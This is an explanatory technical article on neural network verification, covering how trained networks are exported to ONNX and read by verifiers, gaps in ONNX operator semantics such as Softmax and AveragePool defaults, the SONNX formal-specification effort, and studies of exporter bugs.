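# Model translation in neural network verification: ONNX, parsers and whether the verified network is the deployed one

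## How does a trained network reach a verifier, and what does the verdict cover?

Neural network verification uses formal methods, developed for hardware and conventional software, to prove that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The proof is about a mathematical function that a program, the verifier, builds from a model file. That file is a translation of the trained network, and the finished product often runs a further translation. A proof about one version covers the others only if the translations preserved what the proof depends on.

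A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds others called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear rule. The most common rule, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. During training, a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed.

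### What a verifier proves

High accuracy on test images doesn't guarantee accuracy on other images, and a change too small to see can switch a classifier's label. Local robustness rules out such a switch near one chosen image x₀. A network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same label to every image whose pixels all lie within a small number ε of the corresponding pixels of x₀.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general problem with a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output:

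for all x: if P(x), then Q(network(x)).

For local robustness, P(x) means that every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of x₀, and Q means that the label of x₀ has the highest score. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an x that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. The verdict is "violated" if it finds one, "holds" if it shows that none exists, and "unknown" otherwise.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a deliberately minimal verifier called SuperSimple. It first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that most weakens the correct answer. If the search fails, it computes bounds on the outputs. The crudest method uses intervals. Suppose one neuron computes 2a − b − 1.5, where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Its value must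 then lie between 1.8 − 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.3 and 2.2 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.3. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for the correct label's lead over each other label. If all those ranges lie above zero, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs being checked. Otherwise SuperSimple stops without a verdict, while stronger tools split the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness makes a "holds" verdict reliable, but only for the function that the verifier analysed.

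Neural network verifiers work at a useful scale. Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them.

### From the training framework to the verdict

The competition gives every tool its networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that represents a network as a graph of operators with stored weights. It specifies the properties in a separate language, VNN-LIB. The process involves four functions that are useful to distinguish.

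```
training framework  (f)
      |
   exporter
      |
  ONNX file  (f*)
      |
      +-- [graph rewrites] -- parser -- internal representation  (v) -- verdict
      |
      +-- runtime or code generator -- deployed program  (r)
```

The trained model in its framework computes f, and an exporter converts it into an ONNX file that defines f*. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2024) divides this step into five stages: the exporter loads the model as a graph, replaces each framework operation with ONNX operators, optimises the result, writes the file and validates it. Exporting is more like translating a model than saving it, because framework operations and ONNX operators do not match one to one. For example, PyTorch has a single operation that finds the largest entry in each row and its position, while ONNX needs two operators.

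Before verification, someone may rewrite the graph, for instance to merge several networks into one or to remove an operator that the verifier does not support. The verifier's parser then reads the file and builds an internal representation, which defines the function v. These representations differ considerably between tools. Agate, for example, which was new in 2026, combines the network and the property into one new model before analysis. The ONNX specification fixes how a graph is stored on disk but lets each tool choose how to represent it in memory.

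### What an ONNX file contains

mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* prints a small example network, with three inputs and two outputs, in readable form. Its graph has four nodes. The first multiplies the input by a 3×4 table of weights and adds four biases, the second applies ReLU, the third multiplies by a 4×2 table and adds two biases, and the last maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The file stores all 26 weights and biases alongside the nodes.

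Each node lists its operator, inputs and outputs. It may also have attributes, which are settings fixed when the graph is built, such as the amount of padding a convolution adds around an image. The inputs, outputs and stored weights each have a shape and an element type, such as 32-bit floating point or 8-bit integer. The opset number near the top, 21 in this example, identifies the version of the operator definitions that the model uses.

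The meaning of the operators lies outside the file. A node contains the name "Relu" or "Conv", and the reader has to look up the rest in the ONNX documentation, which leaves some details open. Many larger models also keep their weights in a second file, because ONNX's encoding limits a file to two gigabytes. The first file refers to the second by a path relative to its own location.

### The fork, and when a proof survives it

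The ONNX file that goes to the verifier can also go to the product. Under the specification, an implementation may be a runtime that interprets the model, a code generator that translates it into a programming language, a piece of hardware, or a mixture of these. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) used a code generator, onnx2c, to turn competition networks into C programs, then rewrote the VNN-LIB properties as C code to match. The paper warns that fixing one exact C implementation may introduce or remove violations, compared with the idealised network that most verifiers analyse. Whatever the product runs computes r.

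The verifier proves something about v, but the user cares about r. If a parser drops the bias of −1.5 from the neuron in the earlier example, the verifier computes a range from 1.2 to 1.8 and reports that the output is always positive. The proof is correct for v, but the neuron in the file gives −0.3 when a is 0.9 and b is 0.6.

If v and r are the same function, the verdict carries over. It can also carry over when they differ, provided that the difference can be bounded and the property was proven with a large enough margin. For local robustness, let m be the smallest lead that the right label has over any rival in v across the whole input set, and let δ be the most by which any score in r can differ from the same score in v over that set. In the worst case, the right label's score is δ lower in r and a rival's is δ higher, so the lead in r is at least m − 2δ. With a proven lead of 0.05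 and a difference of at most 0.01, the lead in r is at least 0.03, so r is robust too. But a plain "holds" establishes only that m is above zero, so without a stated margin the verdict is certain to carry over only if δ is zero.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, reached the same conclusion from the implementation side in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. They subtract the trained model's error from the largest error a designer will accept, and the remainder is the largest difference they allow on the target computer. If the remainder is zero, the implementation must reproduce the model exactly. They measure the difference as the maximum over a set of test samples, which suits requirements that were checked on those same samples. A verifier's verdict also covers inputs that nobody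 has sampled, so it carries over to the implementation only if δ holds for all of them, which is much harder to establish.

The difference between v and r is at most the difference between v and f* plus the difference between f* and r. An assessor therefore has to examine both the verifier's reading of the file (v against f*) and the product's execution of it (r against f*). A tight bound on one difference is of little use without a similar bound on the other.

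A counterexample is easier to check than a proof because it is a single input that anyone can run through the deployed program. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues ran each reported counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for executing ONNX files, and so compared the tool's claim with an independent reading of the same model. A bug in the last step of Agate's processing produced invalid counterexamples, and the tool ended with 955 results in the table of incorrect answers and missing counterexamples. No equally simple check exists for "holds". If a verifier misreads a file and reports "holds", the organisers find out only if another tool produces a valid counterexample or if the answer was known in advance, as it is in a few benchmarks built for that purpose.

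### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues named the difference between f and f* the implementation gap. They observe that in most publications on neural network verification, researchers prove something about f* and implicitly assume that it extends to f. ONNX offers no translation from f* back to f, so researchers can't apply a guarantee to f by reversing the export. Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. They also count numerical differences as part of the gap, since many verifiers reason about exact real numbers and computers round. In their comparison of existing tools, they credit several, including the verifier Marabou, with at least partly addressing the gap. α,β-CROWN, which went on to win in 2026, is not one of them.

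*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that the property language deliberately leaves the network in its own ONNX file so that a verifier can work on the same file that the product executes. Where that happens, the proof's relevance to the product doesn't depend on f. An exporter's mistake reaches both the verifier and the product, so a proof about f* still applies to the deployed network, even if that network is no longer the one its designers tested.

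Whether the reply holds depends on what people deploy. Of 32 practitioners who told Jajal and colleagues how they deploy, 13 deployed directly from the training framework. For them r comes from f and only the verifier uses the ONNX file, so any export error makes the verified network differ from the deployed one. The sample is small and few of the people surveyed build embedded systems, so the share in safety-critical work may be quite different. The reply also fails when engineers merge several networks into one file to state a property that the older VNN-LIB could not otherwise express. Roy and colleagues concede that the verified file then differs from the set of files that runs in the product.

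Cordeiro and colleagues rightly criticize most verification work for not stating which case it is in. This omission matters more than the missing translation back, because even a perfect inverse of the exporter would leave the parser and the deployed program unexamined.

### Crashes, changed functions and mixed-up files

A crash is the least dangerous failure because it produces no verdict that could be mistaken for a proof. The exporter stops with an error, or the verifier rejects an operator it does not support. Engineers lose time and may be tempted to rewrite the model until it loads.

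A translation can also finish normally and produce a different function. Jajal and colleagues studied 200 closed reports of problems with two ONNX exporters, and about a third concerned models that computed the wrong thing. Somebody noticed those errors, but others can go undetected for a long time, as work on large language models suggests. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compared pairs of programs that were meant to implement the same model in two popular libraries, Transformers and vLLM. Its tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 unreported problems. The comparison didn't involve ONNX, but the mechanism is the same. The function changes while the shapes still match and the outputs look plausible. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robustness certificate for a network with the wrong padding convention, which is "still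 a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

Even when every tool works correctly, a mix-up of files can make the verified network differ from the deployed one. Someone may retrain the network after verification and ship the new version, or pass the wrong file to the verifier. The formats do little to prevent this. A VNN-LIB 2.0 property declares the type and shape of a network's inputs and outputs but deliberately names no ONNX file, so that users don't have to edit their properties after each export. The user pairs the property with a network when starting the verifier, which accepts any network of matching type and shape. The collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu has 45 networks, all with five inputs and five outputs, and four of its properties apply to all of them. If a user confuses two of these networks, the verifier still returns a sound verdict, but about the wrong network.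 Weights stored in separate files can also be mixed up, because the model file identifies them by name and location. The ONNX specification lets the model file record a SHA-1 digest of a weight file, which would expose a substitution, but does not require one.

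## What does an ONNX file specify, and what does it leave open?

Comparing the verifier and the product against an ONNX file makes sense only if the file defines a single function, f*. How well it does so depends largely on the ONNX documentation. If the documentation allows two readings, a verifier and a runtime can both follow it and compute different functions.

### Where the meaning comes from

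The ONNX standard covers graphs, data types and built-in operators. Its rules for graphs and data types are normative, meaning that anyone who implements the format must follow them. A graph can't contain cycles, each node must come after the nodes whose results it uses, and no two nodes may give their outputs the same name. Ordinary floating-point numbers follow IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors use. A model without random-number operators should always return the same output for the same input.

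A file can obey all these rules and still define more than one function. Its author may write a name such as "N" in place of a dimension's size, so that the file defines one function for each size. A stored weight may also appear in the graph's list of inputs, which makes it only a default that a runtime may let the caller replace. If a verifier treats such a weight as a constant, its proof does not cover runs in which the caller supplies a different value. Engineers can easily close both gaps by fixing the sizes and, as the document advises, keeping constants out of the input list.

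The normative document describes a machine-readable file that would define each operator set, but adds that no known ONNX implementation processes such files. Implementers instead rely on documentation pages, one per operator. In its contributor guide, ONNX asks for a detailed description of every new operator, a formula or pseudocode, a reference implementation in Python and a set of tests. At least one well-known framework must already implement the operator, so that reviewers can see how it behaves. If NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, has the same operation, contributors should prefer NumPy's semantics. An operator's meaning therefore depends on a page of prose, a Python program, some test cases and often an outside library, and the guide has no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

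Some operators have a firmer definition, as a small graph of simpler operators. ONNX calls these operators "functions". Slides from the ONNX group responsible for operators list a "clear and unambiguous specification" among the group's goals and describe functions as executable specifications that help to reach it. But the simpler operators are themselves defined in prose, and a runtime may ignore the graph and use its own faster code for the operator.

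### Versions, and a Softmax that changes its answer

ONNX operators change over time. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023), an early version of Jajal and colleagues' study of exporters, counted 18 operator sets (opsets) by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. Many updates are harmless. For example, the two latest versions of convolution, from opsets 11 and 22, differ only in that the newer one also accepts bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.

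The normative document forbids changing the meaning of a stable operator, which is consistent with the 217 updates only if a name and a version together identify an operator. An updated operator gets a new version, and the old definition remains valid for old models. To interpret a node, a tool uses the latest version of the operator that is no newer than the opset stated in the file. A model with opset 21 therefore uses version 11 of convolution, because version 22 is newer than its opset.

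Softmax shows what happens if a tool gets this wrong. The operator turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. When the scores form a table or a larger array, the tool also has to know which entries to add together. An attribute called axis controls this, and ONNX's *Softmax* page shows that both its default and its effect changed in opset 13:

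- Under opset 11, the default axis is 1. The operator flattens all dimensions from that axis onward into a single row and divides by the sum over the whole row. (ONNX counts dimensions from 0.)
- Under opset 13, the default axis is −1, which stands for the last dimension. The operator divides by the sum along that dimension alone.

For a 1×2×2 input of zeros, every entry contributes e⁰ = 1 to the softmax sum. Under opset 11, the sum covers all four entries, so each output is 1/4 = 0.25. Under opset 13, each row of two entries is summed separately, so each output is 1/2 = 0.5. The property "every output is at most 0.3" is therefore true under opset 11 and false under opset 13.

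The same happens over a whole set of inputs, which is what a verifier would check. Let every entry vary between −0.1 and 0.1. Under opset 11, an output is largest when its own entry is 0.1 and the other three are −0.1:

e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 3e^−0.1) ≈ 0.289

Under opset 11, the property holds for the whole set. Under opset 13, the two outputs in each row add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and the property fails for every input. A verifier that applied the opset 11 rule to an opset 13 model would therefore wrongly report that the property holds, even if its proof were valid under the opset 11 rule.

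This bug can go unnoticed for a long time because most classifiers apply Softmax to a table with one row per image and one column per class, where the two defaults give the same result. Engineers can avoid it by exporting models with the axis explicitly set to the last dimension, where both rules agree. Setting "axis = 1" is not enough, because the older version still flattens everything after that axis. Changing the opset number in a file by hand is also dangerous, since it can change the function even though the graph and weights stay the same. ONNX supplies a converter that is meant to adjust the nodes as well.

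Even documentation can fail to make the distinction clear. The *Softmax* page in Huawei's documentation for its Ascend AI processors gives −1 as the default axis and lists support for opsets 8 to 18. Anyone who relied on that page to interpret an opset 11 model would get the wrong function, although the software itself may handle older models correctly, for instance by filling in the axis during import.

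Occasionally an operator's definition is itself wrong. While preparing ONNX Runtime for ONNX 1.18, its developers noted that version 18 of the GroupNormalization operator was deprecated "because its spec was wrong". A tool that had followed that specification exactly would have conformed to the standard but computed something the standard's designers didn't intend.

### What the operator pages leave out

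Cordeiro and colleagues complained that ONNX has no formal semantics, using convolution as their example. When they consulted ONNX's *Conv* page in September 2024, its only description of the computation was that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". The page has since reached version 22, but it still has the same sentence and no formula, although ONNX's guide now requires a formula or pseudocode for new operators.

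A convolution slides a small table of weights, the filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. In mathematics, convolution reverses the filter first, but neural network frameworks don't. For example, in one dimension, if the filter is (1, 0, −1) and the image values under it are (1, 2, 3), the result is 1 − 3 = −2 without reversal and 3 − 1 = 2 with it. ONNX's documentation page for its convolution operator, Conv, doesn't specify which version it uses. The page's examples don't resolve this either, because they all use a 3×3 filter of ones, which reversal doesn't change.

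The page also explains how many pixels the padding adds around the image but not their value, but the examples show that it must be zero. In one example, the top left corner of the image contains 0, 1, 5 and 6, and the output there is 12, which is their sum.

The page lacks a formula, as Cordeiro and colleagues say, but it is more useful than their description suggests. It specifies the padding, the step between filter positions, the grouping of channels and the shapes of all inputs. Version 11 also improved on version 1 by adding a default step of 1. Valot and colleagues are less critical, saying that at the most abstract level of detail they distinguish, ONNX has a mathematical semantics that "more or less" meets their first objective. A verifier's developer is also unlikely to reverse the filters by accident, because the accuracy of any trained network would collapse. The missing formula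 matters most for proving a parser correct, which requires an exact statement of what the parser should produce.

Other omissions are more likely to cause trouble in practice, because reasonable implementations differ. ONNX's *Add* operator, which performs element-wise addition, has accepted 8-bit and 16-bit integers since opset 14. A signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. If a network adds 100 and 100, one processor may wrap around and return −56, while another may stop at the maximum and return 127. The operator's documentation page does not specify either behaviour. A verifier for a network that uses small integers to save memory therefore has to choose one, and its choice may not match the behaviour of the deployed product.

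ONNX also doesn't fix the order of floating-point arithmetic. Computers round after each step, so the order can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the added 1 is rounded away. A single convolution output can be the sum of thousands of products, and each runtime adds them in an order that suits its hardware. The official tests allow for this by accepting results within a tolerance. According to a comment in the test code on ONNX's *LogSoftmax* page, the tolerance "still allows differences between backend implementations".

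The formulas that do appear on operator pages are best read as statements about exact real numbers. For Softmax, the page gives Exp(input) divided by the sum of Exp(input). One of its tests uses inputs around 10,000, for which e raised to the input is far too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so a program that followed the formula literally would divide infinity by infinity. The expected outputs are between 0.03 and 0.65. A program can obtain them by first subtracting the largest input from every input, which doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic.

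For a network that uses floating-point numbers, f* is therefore an ideal function that every runtime approximates, and ONNX sets no general limit on the error. This means we cannot use the standard alone to check the previous section's condition, that a verdict still holds if the proven margin is more than twice the difference δ between two versions. We also need to establish δ for the program that runs in the product.

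### Average pooling and the danger of defaults

Average pooling shrinks an image by replacing each small window of pixels with its average. When a window extends past the edge, the designer must decide whether the padded cells count towards the average. Suppose a 2×2 window at the corner covers one real pixel of value 4 and three padded zeros. The average is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 if the padding counts and 4/1 = 4 if it doesn't.

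Both ONNX and PyTorch control this choice with a setting called count_include_pad, but their defaults are opposite. ONNX's *AveragePool* page lists a default of 0, which excludes the padding, while PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.avg_pool2d* page lists True, which includes it. PyTorch allows the corner window because, according to its *AvgPool2d* page, padding can be up to half the window's width. With default settings, the same layer returns 1 in PyTorch and 4 in ONNX.

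A correct exporter writes count_include_pad = 1 into the file. If it omits the attribute, the file is still valid and unambiguous, but f* differs from f. A property such as "the output is at most 2" then holds for the trained layer on this input but fails for the exported one. A parser that ignores the attribute introduces the same error between f* and v.

The official ONNX tests include two examples that differ only in this setting. The input is a 5×5 image numbered from 1 to 25, with a 5×5 window and two pixels of padding on each side. At the top left corner, the window covers nine real pixels that add up to 63. The output is 63/9 = 7 if the average leaves out the padding and 63/25 = 2.52 if it counts the padding. In the centre, where the window covers no padding, both versions give 13, so comparing only the middle of an image would miss the difference.

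The AveragePool page also shows how ONNX relies on other projects. For the output size, it links to TensorFlow's documentation and to PyTorch's page for a different operator, max pooling. The PyTorch link leads to the documentation for the current stable release, so the linked content can change while the ONNX version number stays the same.

The page gives its own formulas for the output size, but they need to be read with the surrounding text. One test uses a 2×2 image, one pixel of padding on every side, a 3×3 window and a step of 3, with sizes rounded up. The formula gives (2 + 2 − 2 − 1)/3 + 1 = 1⅓ along each side, which rounds up to 2. The expected output has size 1, because a separate sentence on the page excludes any window that would start in the padding on the right. A tool that implemented only the formula would produce an output of the wrong shape.

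### What the model checker tests

ONNX provides a checker that validates the form of a model file. It checks whether required fields are present, nodes are in a valid order, each operator exists in the stated opset, and each node has a permitted number of inputs and suitable attributes. It can also infer the shapes of intermediate results and report contradictions.

The checker doesn't run the network and has no access to the trained model the file came from, so it can detect a malformed translation but not a well-formed translation of the wrong function. Both Softmax models and both average pooling models pass because each is a valid ONNX graph. A file with corrupted weights also passes if the shapes are right.

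In its security assurance case, ONNX (2026) describes its model checker as "best-effort" and warns that a model it accepts may still contain nodes that break the specification. Loading a model does not run the checker automatically, so a verifier that only loads a file skips this test. The loader also accepts and keeps fields that it doesn't recognise, so that older software can open newer files.

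The reference implementation is more informative about meaning because it executes the operators. An engineer can run a model through it and compare the outputs with those of a verifier's parser or a runtime. This is a useful check, but the reference implementation is a poor basis for a safety argument by itself. According to the same document, it is not yet considered safe for production use on untrusted files, and ONNX's automated testing with random inputs doesn't cover it yet.

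### SONNX: a stricter definition

VNN-LIB 2.0 works around the missing semantics by defining properties without fixing what each ONNX operator means. A more direct remedy is to write the missing definitions, which is the task of SONNX (Safe ONNX), a working group in the ONNX community. It is developing a profile, a narrower and more precise version of the standard, for safety-critical systems. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists the participants, who include Critical Software, Airbus, Thales, ONERA, the French research organisation CEA and the University of Minho. The group aims to remove ambiguity from model specifications, give operators and graphs a formal semantics and make implementations traceable to their models, as certification requires. Jenn, in *SONNX*, a 2026 talk for the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, added the aim of meeting industrial needs "without diverging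 from the standard". This matters because a separate safety format would need its own exporters and verifiers and would add another translation to the chain.

The group's method is easiest to follow with Add. The ordinary ONNX page describes the operator in one sentence, as element-wise addition with "Numpy-style broadcasting", and lists the number types it accepts. Broadcasting means stretching a smaller input to fit a larger one, for example by adding the same row of three numbers to both rows of a 2×3 table. To learn the exact rules, a reader has to go to another document. The public repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which grew out of SONNX and accompanies a 2026 paper, replaces that one page with three layers:

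```
operators/add/add.md     informal specification, for people
operators/add/formal/    formal specification, in Why3
operators/add/code/      C code extracted from the formal part
```

The informal document describes the operation in words, mathematical notation and examples. It also lists the restrictions on inputs and attributes, including those that SONNX adds to ONNX's own. For instance, a profile could rule out broadcasting by requiring both inputs of Add to have the same shape.

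This document is the basis for a specification in Why3, a system for writing programs together with mathematical statements about them and proving that the programs satisfy those statements. The specification has two levels. The abstract level treats a tensor, which is a list, table or higher-dimensional array of numbers, as a mathematical object. For example, adding two tensors A and B of the same shape must give an output C that satisfies C[i] = A[i] + B[i] at every index i. Nothing at this level depends on how a computer stores the numbers or in which order it visits them.

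The concrete level is a program with loops and memory. It stores a tensor as one long array, row after row, so the entry in row i and column j of a 2×3 table is at position 3i + j, counting from zero. The program provably refines the abstract specification, which means that it can only produce results the specification allows. Why3 breaks this claim into smaller statements, such as that a loop never reads past the end of an array, and passes them to automatic provers. It then translates the program into C. The proofs are public and anyone can replay them with the right versions of Why3 and the provers, although some proofs also depend on steps done by hand.

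The proof covers only the relation between the two formal levels. Human reviewers still have to check that the abstract level matches the informal document, and that the informal document matches what ONNX users mean by Add. There is little risk of a mismatch for Add. Convolution has padding, strides, dilations and groups, so a reviewer has much more to compare, and an error in the abstract level would carry over into the C code even though the proof was valid.

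### How far SONNX has come

In January 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues called the group "embryonic". By 2026 it had working examples, though its members still described the profile as a goal. The repository covers a subset of operators described as well-defined. Its guide shows the full three-layer structure for Add and Sigmoid and mentions informal documents for convolution and matrix multiplication. Its one complete network is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and applies Sigmoid to it. This covers a very small share of the operators that ONNX defines, and the network is much simpler than those in the verification competition.

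Critical Software reports two papers accepted at 2026 conferences. One covers the operators and demonstrates a proof of a network property such as robustness. The other defines how a whole graph executes. The abstract version of that definition leaves some freedom in the execution, and the paper includes a proof that a concrete version is deterministic and gives correct results. Graphs need their own definition because proofs about Add and Sigmoid don't establish that a tool connects the two nodes correctly.

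*Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, a student project by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, shows how much work remains even for a small network. The students took C code generated from Why3 specifications and added contracts, which formally state what each piece of code requires and guarantees. They wrote contracts for nine operators and used the tool Frama-C to check LeNet-5, a small 1998 network that recognises handwritten digits. All 325 proof obligations succeeded. The proof shows that the program never reads or writes outside its memory and that the shapes match from layer to layer, but a program could satisfy it and still compute the wrong values. It also relies only on the operators' contracts, not on code that implements them. The students proved that matrix multiplication and two simpler operators compute the right values, and left the arithmetic of convolution and all floating-point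 rounding to future work.

Critical Software expects the main practical result to be a verified reference implementation against which engineers can test faster ones, and this seems the most promising near-term use. Products will rarely run the extracted C code itself, because it is written for clarity rather than speed. For operators that SONNX has finished, these tests use a much firmer definition than the current Python reference implementation provides.

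### A definition does not make tools follow it

A precise specification does not ensure that tools implement it correctly. GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, comes in an exact and an approximate version. ONNX has had an attribute to choose between them since opset 20 and gives a formula for each. In February 2026 a developer, huenwei-arch, reported that TVM, a compiler for neural networks, ignored the attribute and always used the exact version. For an input of 2, the exact formula gives about 1.9545 and the approximate one about 1.9546. The error is small, but it recurs at every GELU operator set to the approximate version.

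Average pooling provides a larger example. In the same month, ONNX Runtime's *Fix incorrect pad indices in AveragePool count_include_pad computation* corrected a bug in the count_include_pad setting. ONNX had always documented the order of an image's padding values as top, left, bottom, right, but the code used the second value where it needed the third. The mistake has no effect when padding is equal on all sides. With padding only at the bottom and right, the runtime left padded cells out of the count and divided by too small a number.

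A tool's design can make a setting hard to support. Eclipse's *Supporting `count_include_pad` attribute for `AvgPooling`* explains that Aidge, an open-source platform for AI on embedded devices, pads the image in one step and averages it in another. The averaging step therefore receives the padding as zeros that are indistinguishable from real pixels. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4) with one zero added at each end and a window of three, the last output should be 3.5 if the padding is excluded, but averaging all three values in the window gives 7/3, or about 2.33.

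The usual check on conformance is ONNX's official test suite. According to emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026), the company's C code generator passes about 98% of the tests, roughly the same as the ONNX reference implementation. That is a good result for a general-purpose tool, but an assessor needs to know whether the failed tests involve any operator in the network being assessed. An incorrect program can also pass tests. For example, one that reversed every filter would satisfy all the examples on the Conv page, and probably only a test with a less symmetrical filter, or with a whole trained network, would reveal the error.

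## How often do exporters produce a wrong ONNX model?

The first translation in the chain turns the trained model (f) into an ONNX file (f*), and for ordinary models it usually works. In a test of about 2,600 exports of real models, fewer than 1% produced outputs measurably different from the original model's. Artificial models with unusual combinations of operators did much worse. Both results predate the exporter that PyTorch now uses by default.

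### From a Python program to an ONNX file

An exporter first needs the model as a graph. TensorFlow traditionally builds a graph before it computes anything, but a PyTorch model is a Python program whose operations are determined as it runs, so the exporter has to identify them.

It then converts the nodes. The row-maximum example from Jajal and colleagues uses PyTorch's torch.max. For a table with the rows (1, 5, 2) and (7, 3, 4), torch.max returns the largest entry in each row, (5, 7), and its position, (1, 0). In ONNX, ReduceMax gives the entries and ArgMax gives the positions, so the exporter has to create two nodes, make both work along the rows, and connect each later operation to the right one. Every framework operation needs a translation rule of this kind, so mistakes can occur in many places.

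The third stage optimises the graph, for example by merging neighbouring operators, and can introduce new errors. The exporter then writes the file and validates it. Validation may only check that the file is valid ONNX, or it may also run the original and exported models and compare their outputs.

### How tracing freezes a choice

PyTorch's older exporter builds its graph by tracing. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.onnx.utils*, it runs the model once on an example input and records the operations. The recording contains only the operations from that run, so it can't represent a branch that depends on the data.

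Suppose a model computes a steering command between −10 and 10, then halves it if the speed is above 100. If the engineer exports the model with an example speed of 120, the export records the halving but not the speed check, so the file halves every command. A verifier could then prove that the command never exceeds 5, although the trained model returns commands of up to 10 at low speed. With an example speed of 50, the file would never halve the command.

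PyTorch prints a warning that the value "will be treated as a constant in the future", which a user quotes in the forum thread *Scripting vs tracing*. But the export still finishes and produces a valid file, and an engineer who sees many warnings may well ignore this one.

Tracing can freeze an input in the same way. PyTorch's own test code, *test verification*, contains a small model built to trigger the fault. The model adds two inputs, x and y, but reads y in a way that tracing can't follow, so the exporter stores the example value of y as a constant. If that value was 3, the exported model computes x + 3 whatever y is. Comparing it with the original on the example input shows no difference, because y is 3 in that input.

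### What 200 bug reports contain

Jajal and colleagues examined closed GitHub issues about two exporters, torch.onnx for PyTorch and tf2onnx for TensorFlow. They started with 1,608 issues, kept the 569 that contained enough information to diagnose, and drew 100 at random for each exporter.

Node conversion accounted for 148 of the 200 failures, or 74%. Another 19 arose during optimisation and 11 while loading the model, and the rest arose in other stages or could not be assigned to one. The exporter crashed in 112 cases (56%) and produced a wrong model in 65 (33%). The paper defines a wrong model as one that is syntactically sound but semantically incorrect.

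The causes of the 65 wrong models were:

| Cause | tf2onnx | torch.onnx | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type problem | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Algorithmic error | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Shape problem | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Incompatibility | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 4 | 4 |

"Type problem" covers mistakes about a single operator and about the kind of number it handles. For example, 7 divided by 2 is 3.5 in floating point, but an exporter that marks both numbers as integers can turn the result into 3. Algorithmic errors include faulty tracing and faulty optimisation. Shape problems concern the dimensions of inputs and outputs. Incompatibilities arise between parts of the exporter or with outside libraries such as ONNX.

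If crashes are included, tf2onnx had three times as many algorithmic errors as torch.onnx, mostly in its optimisations. Jajal and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is who maintains each converter. PyTorch's engineers maintain torch.onnx, while the ONNX team maintains tf2onnx and may understand TensorFlow less well.

They also tested whether changes to ONNX cause failures, as the Softmax example might suggest. They compared the number of operators that changed in each release with the number of failures reported before the next release. The rank correlation was weak (0.34, where 1 is a perfect match), and they rejected the hypothesis. However, the failures were hard to date because many reports didn't state an ONNX version.

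A third of the reported failures were wrong models, but nobody counted the exports that succeeded, so these percentages don't measure how likely an export is to be wrong. A single reported fault may also have affected thousands of models, or only one.

The sample probably also understates the share of wrong models, because a crash is obvious but a user notices a wrong model only by comparing outputs. In the forum thread *Onnx export using Torch gives wrong results*, a user describes an image classifier whose exported version gives different scores for identical inputs, but the description doesn't establish a cause. A sample limited to diagnosable issues would probably exclude a case like that.

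### Testing the exporters directly

Jajal and colleagues estimated how often exports fail by giving each original model and its exported version the same inputs and comparing the outputs, a method called differential testing. They tested 1,761 real models that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow form, and 3,544 artificial ones generated with NNSmith, a tool that assembles random but valid networks. They ran each exported model in ONNX Runtime and counted a mismatch if any output differed from the original's by 10⁻⁷ or more.

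They summarise the result as mismatches in 20 of 1,605 real models (1%) and 320 of 3,544 synthetic ones (9%). The synthetic figure is too flattering, because most of those models never produced an output to compare. Counting only the exports that ran gives a different picture:

| Exporter and models | Attempted | Ran | Mismatched | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tf2onnx, real | 1,761 | 1,221 | 9 | 0.7% |
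| torch.onnx, real | 1,761 | 1,372 | 11 | 0.8% |
| tf2onnx, synthetic | 1,820 | 263 | 220 | 84% |
| torch.onnx, synthetic | 1,724 | 981 | 100 | 10% |

Across all synthetic models, the share rises from 9% to 26%. Exporters did far better on real models, probably because developers build and test exporters with such models in mind. Even so, tf2onnx correctly converted 183 versions of the language model T5 but failed to convert 56 others with the same architecture, and Jajal and colleagues could not find out why.

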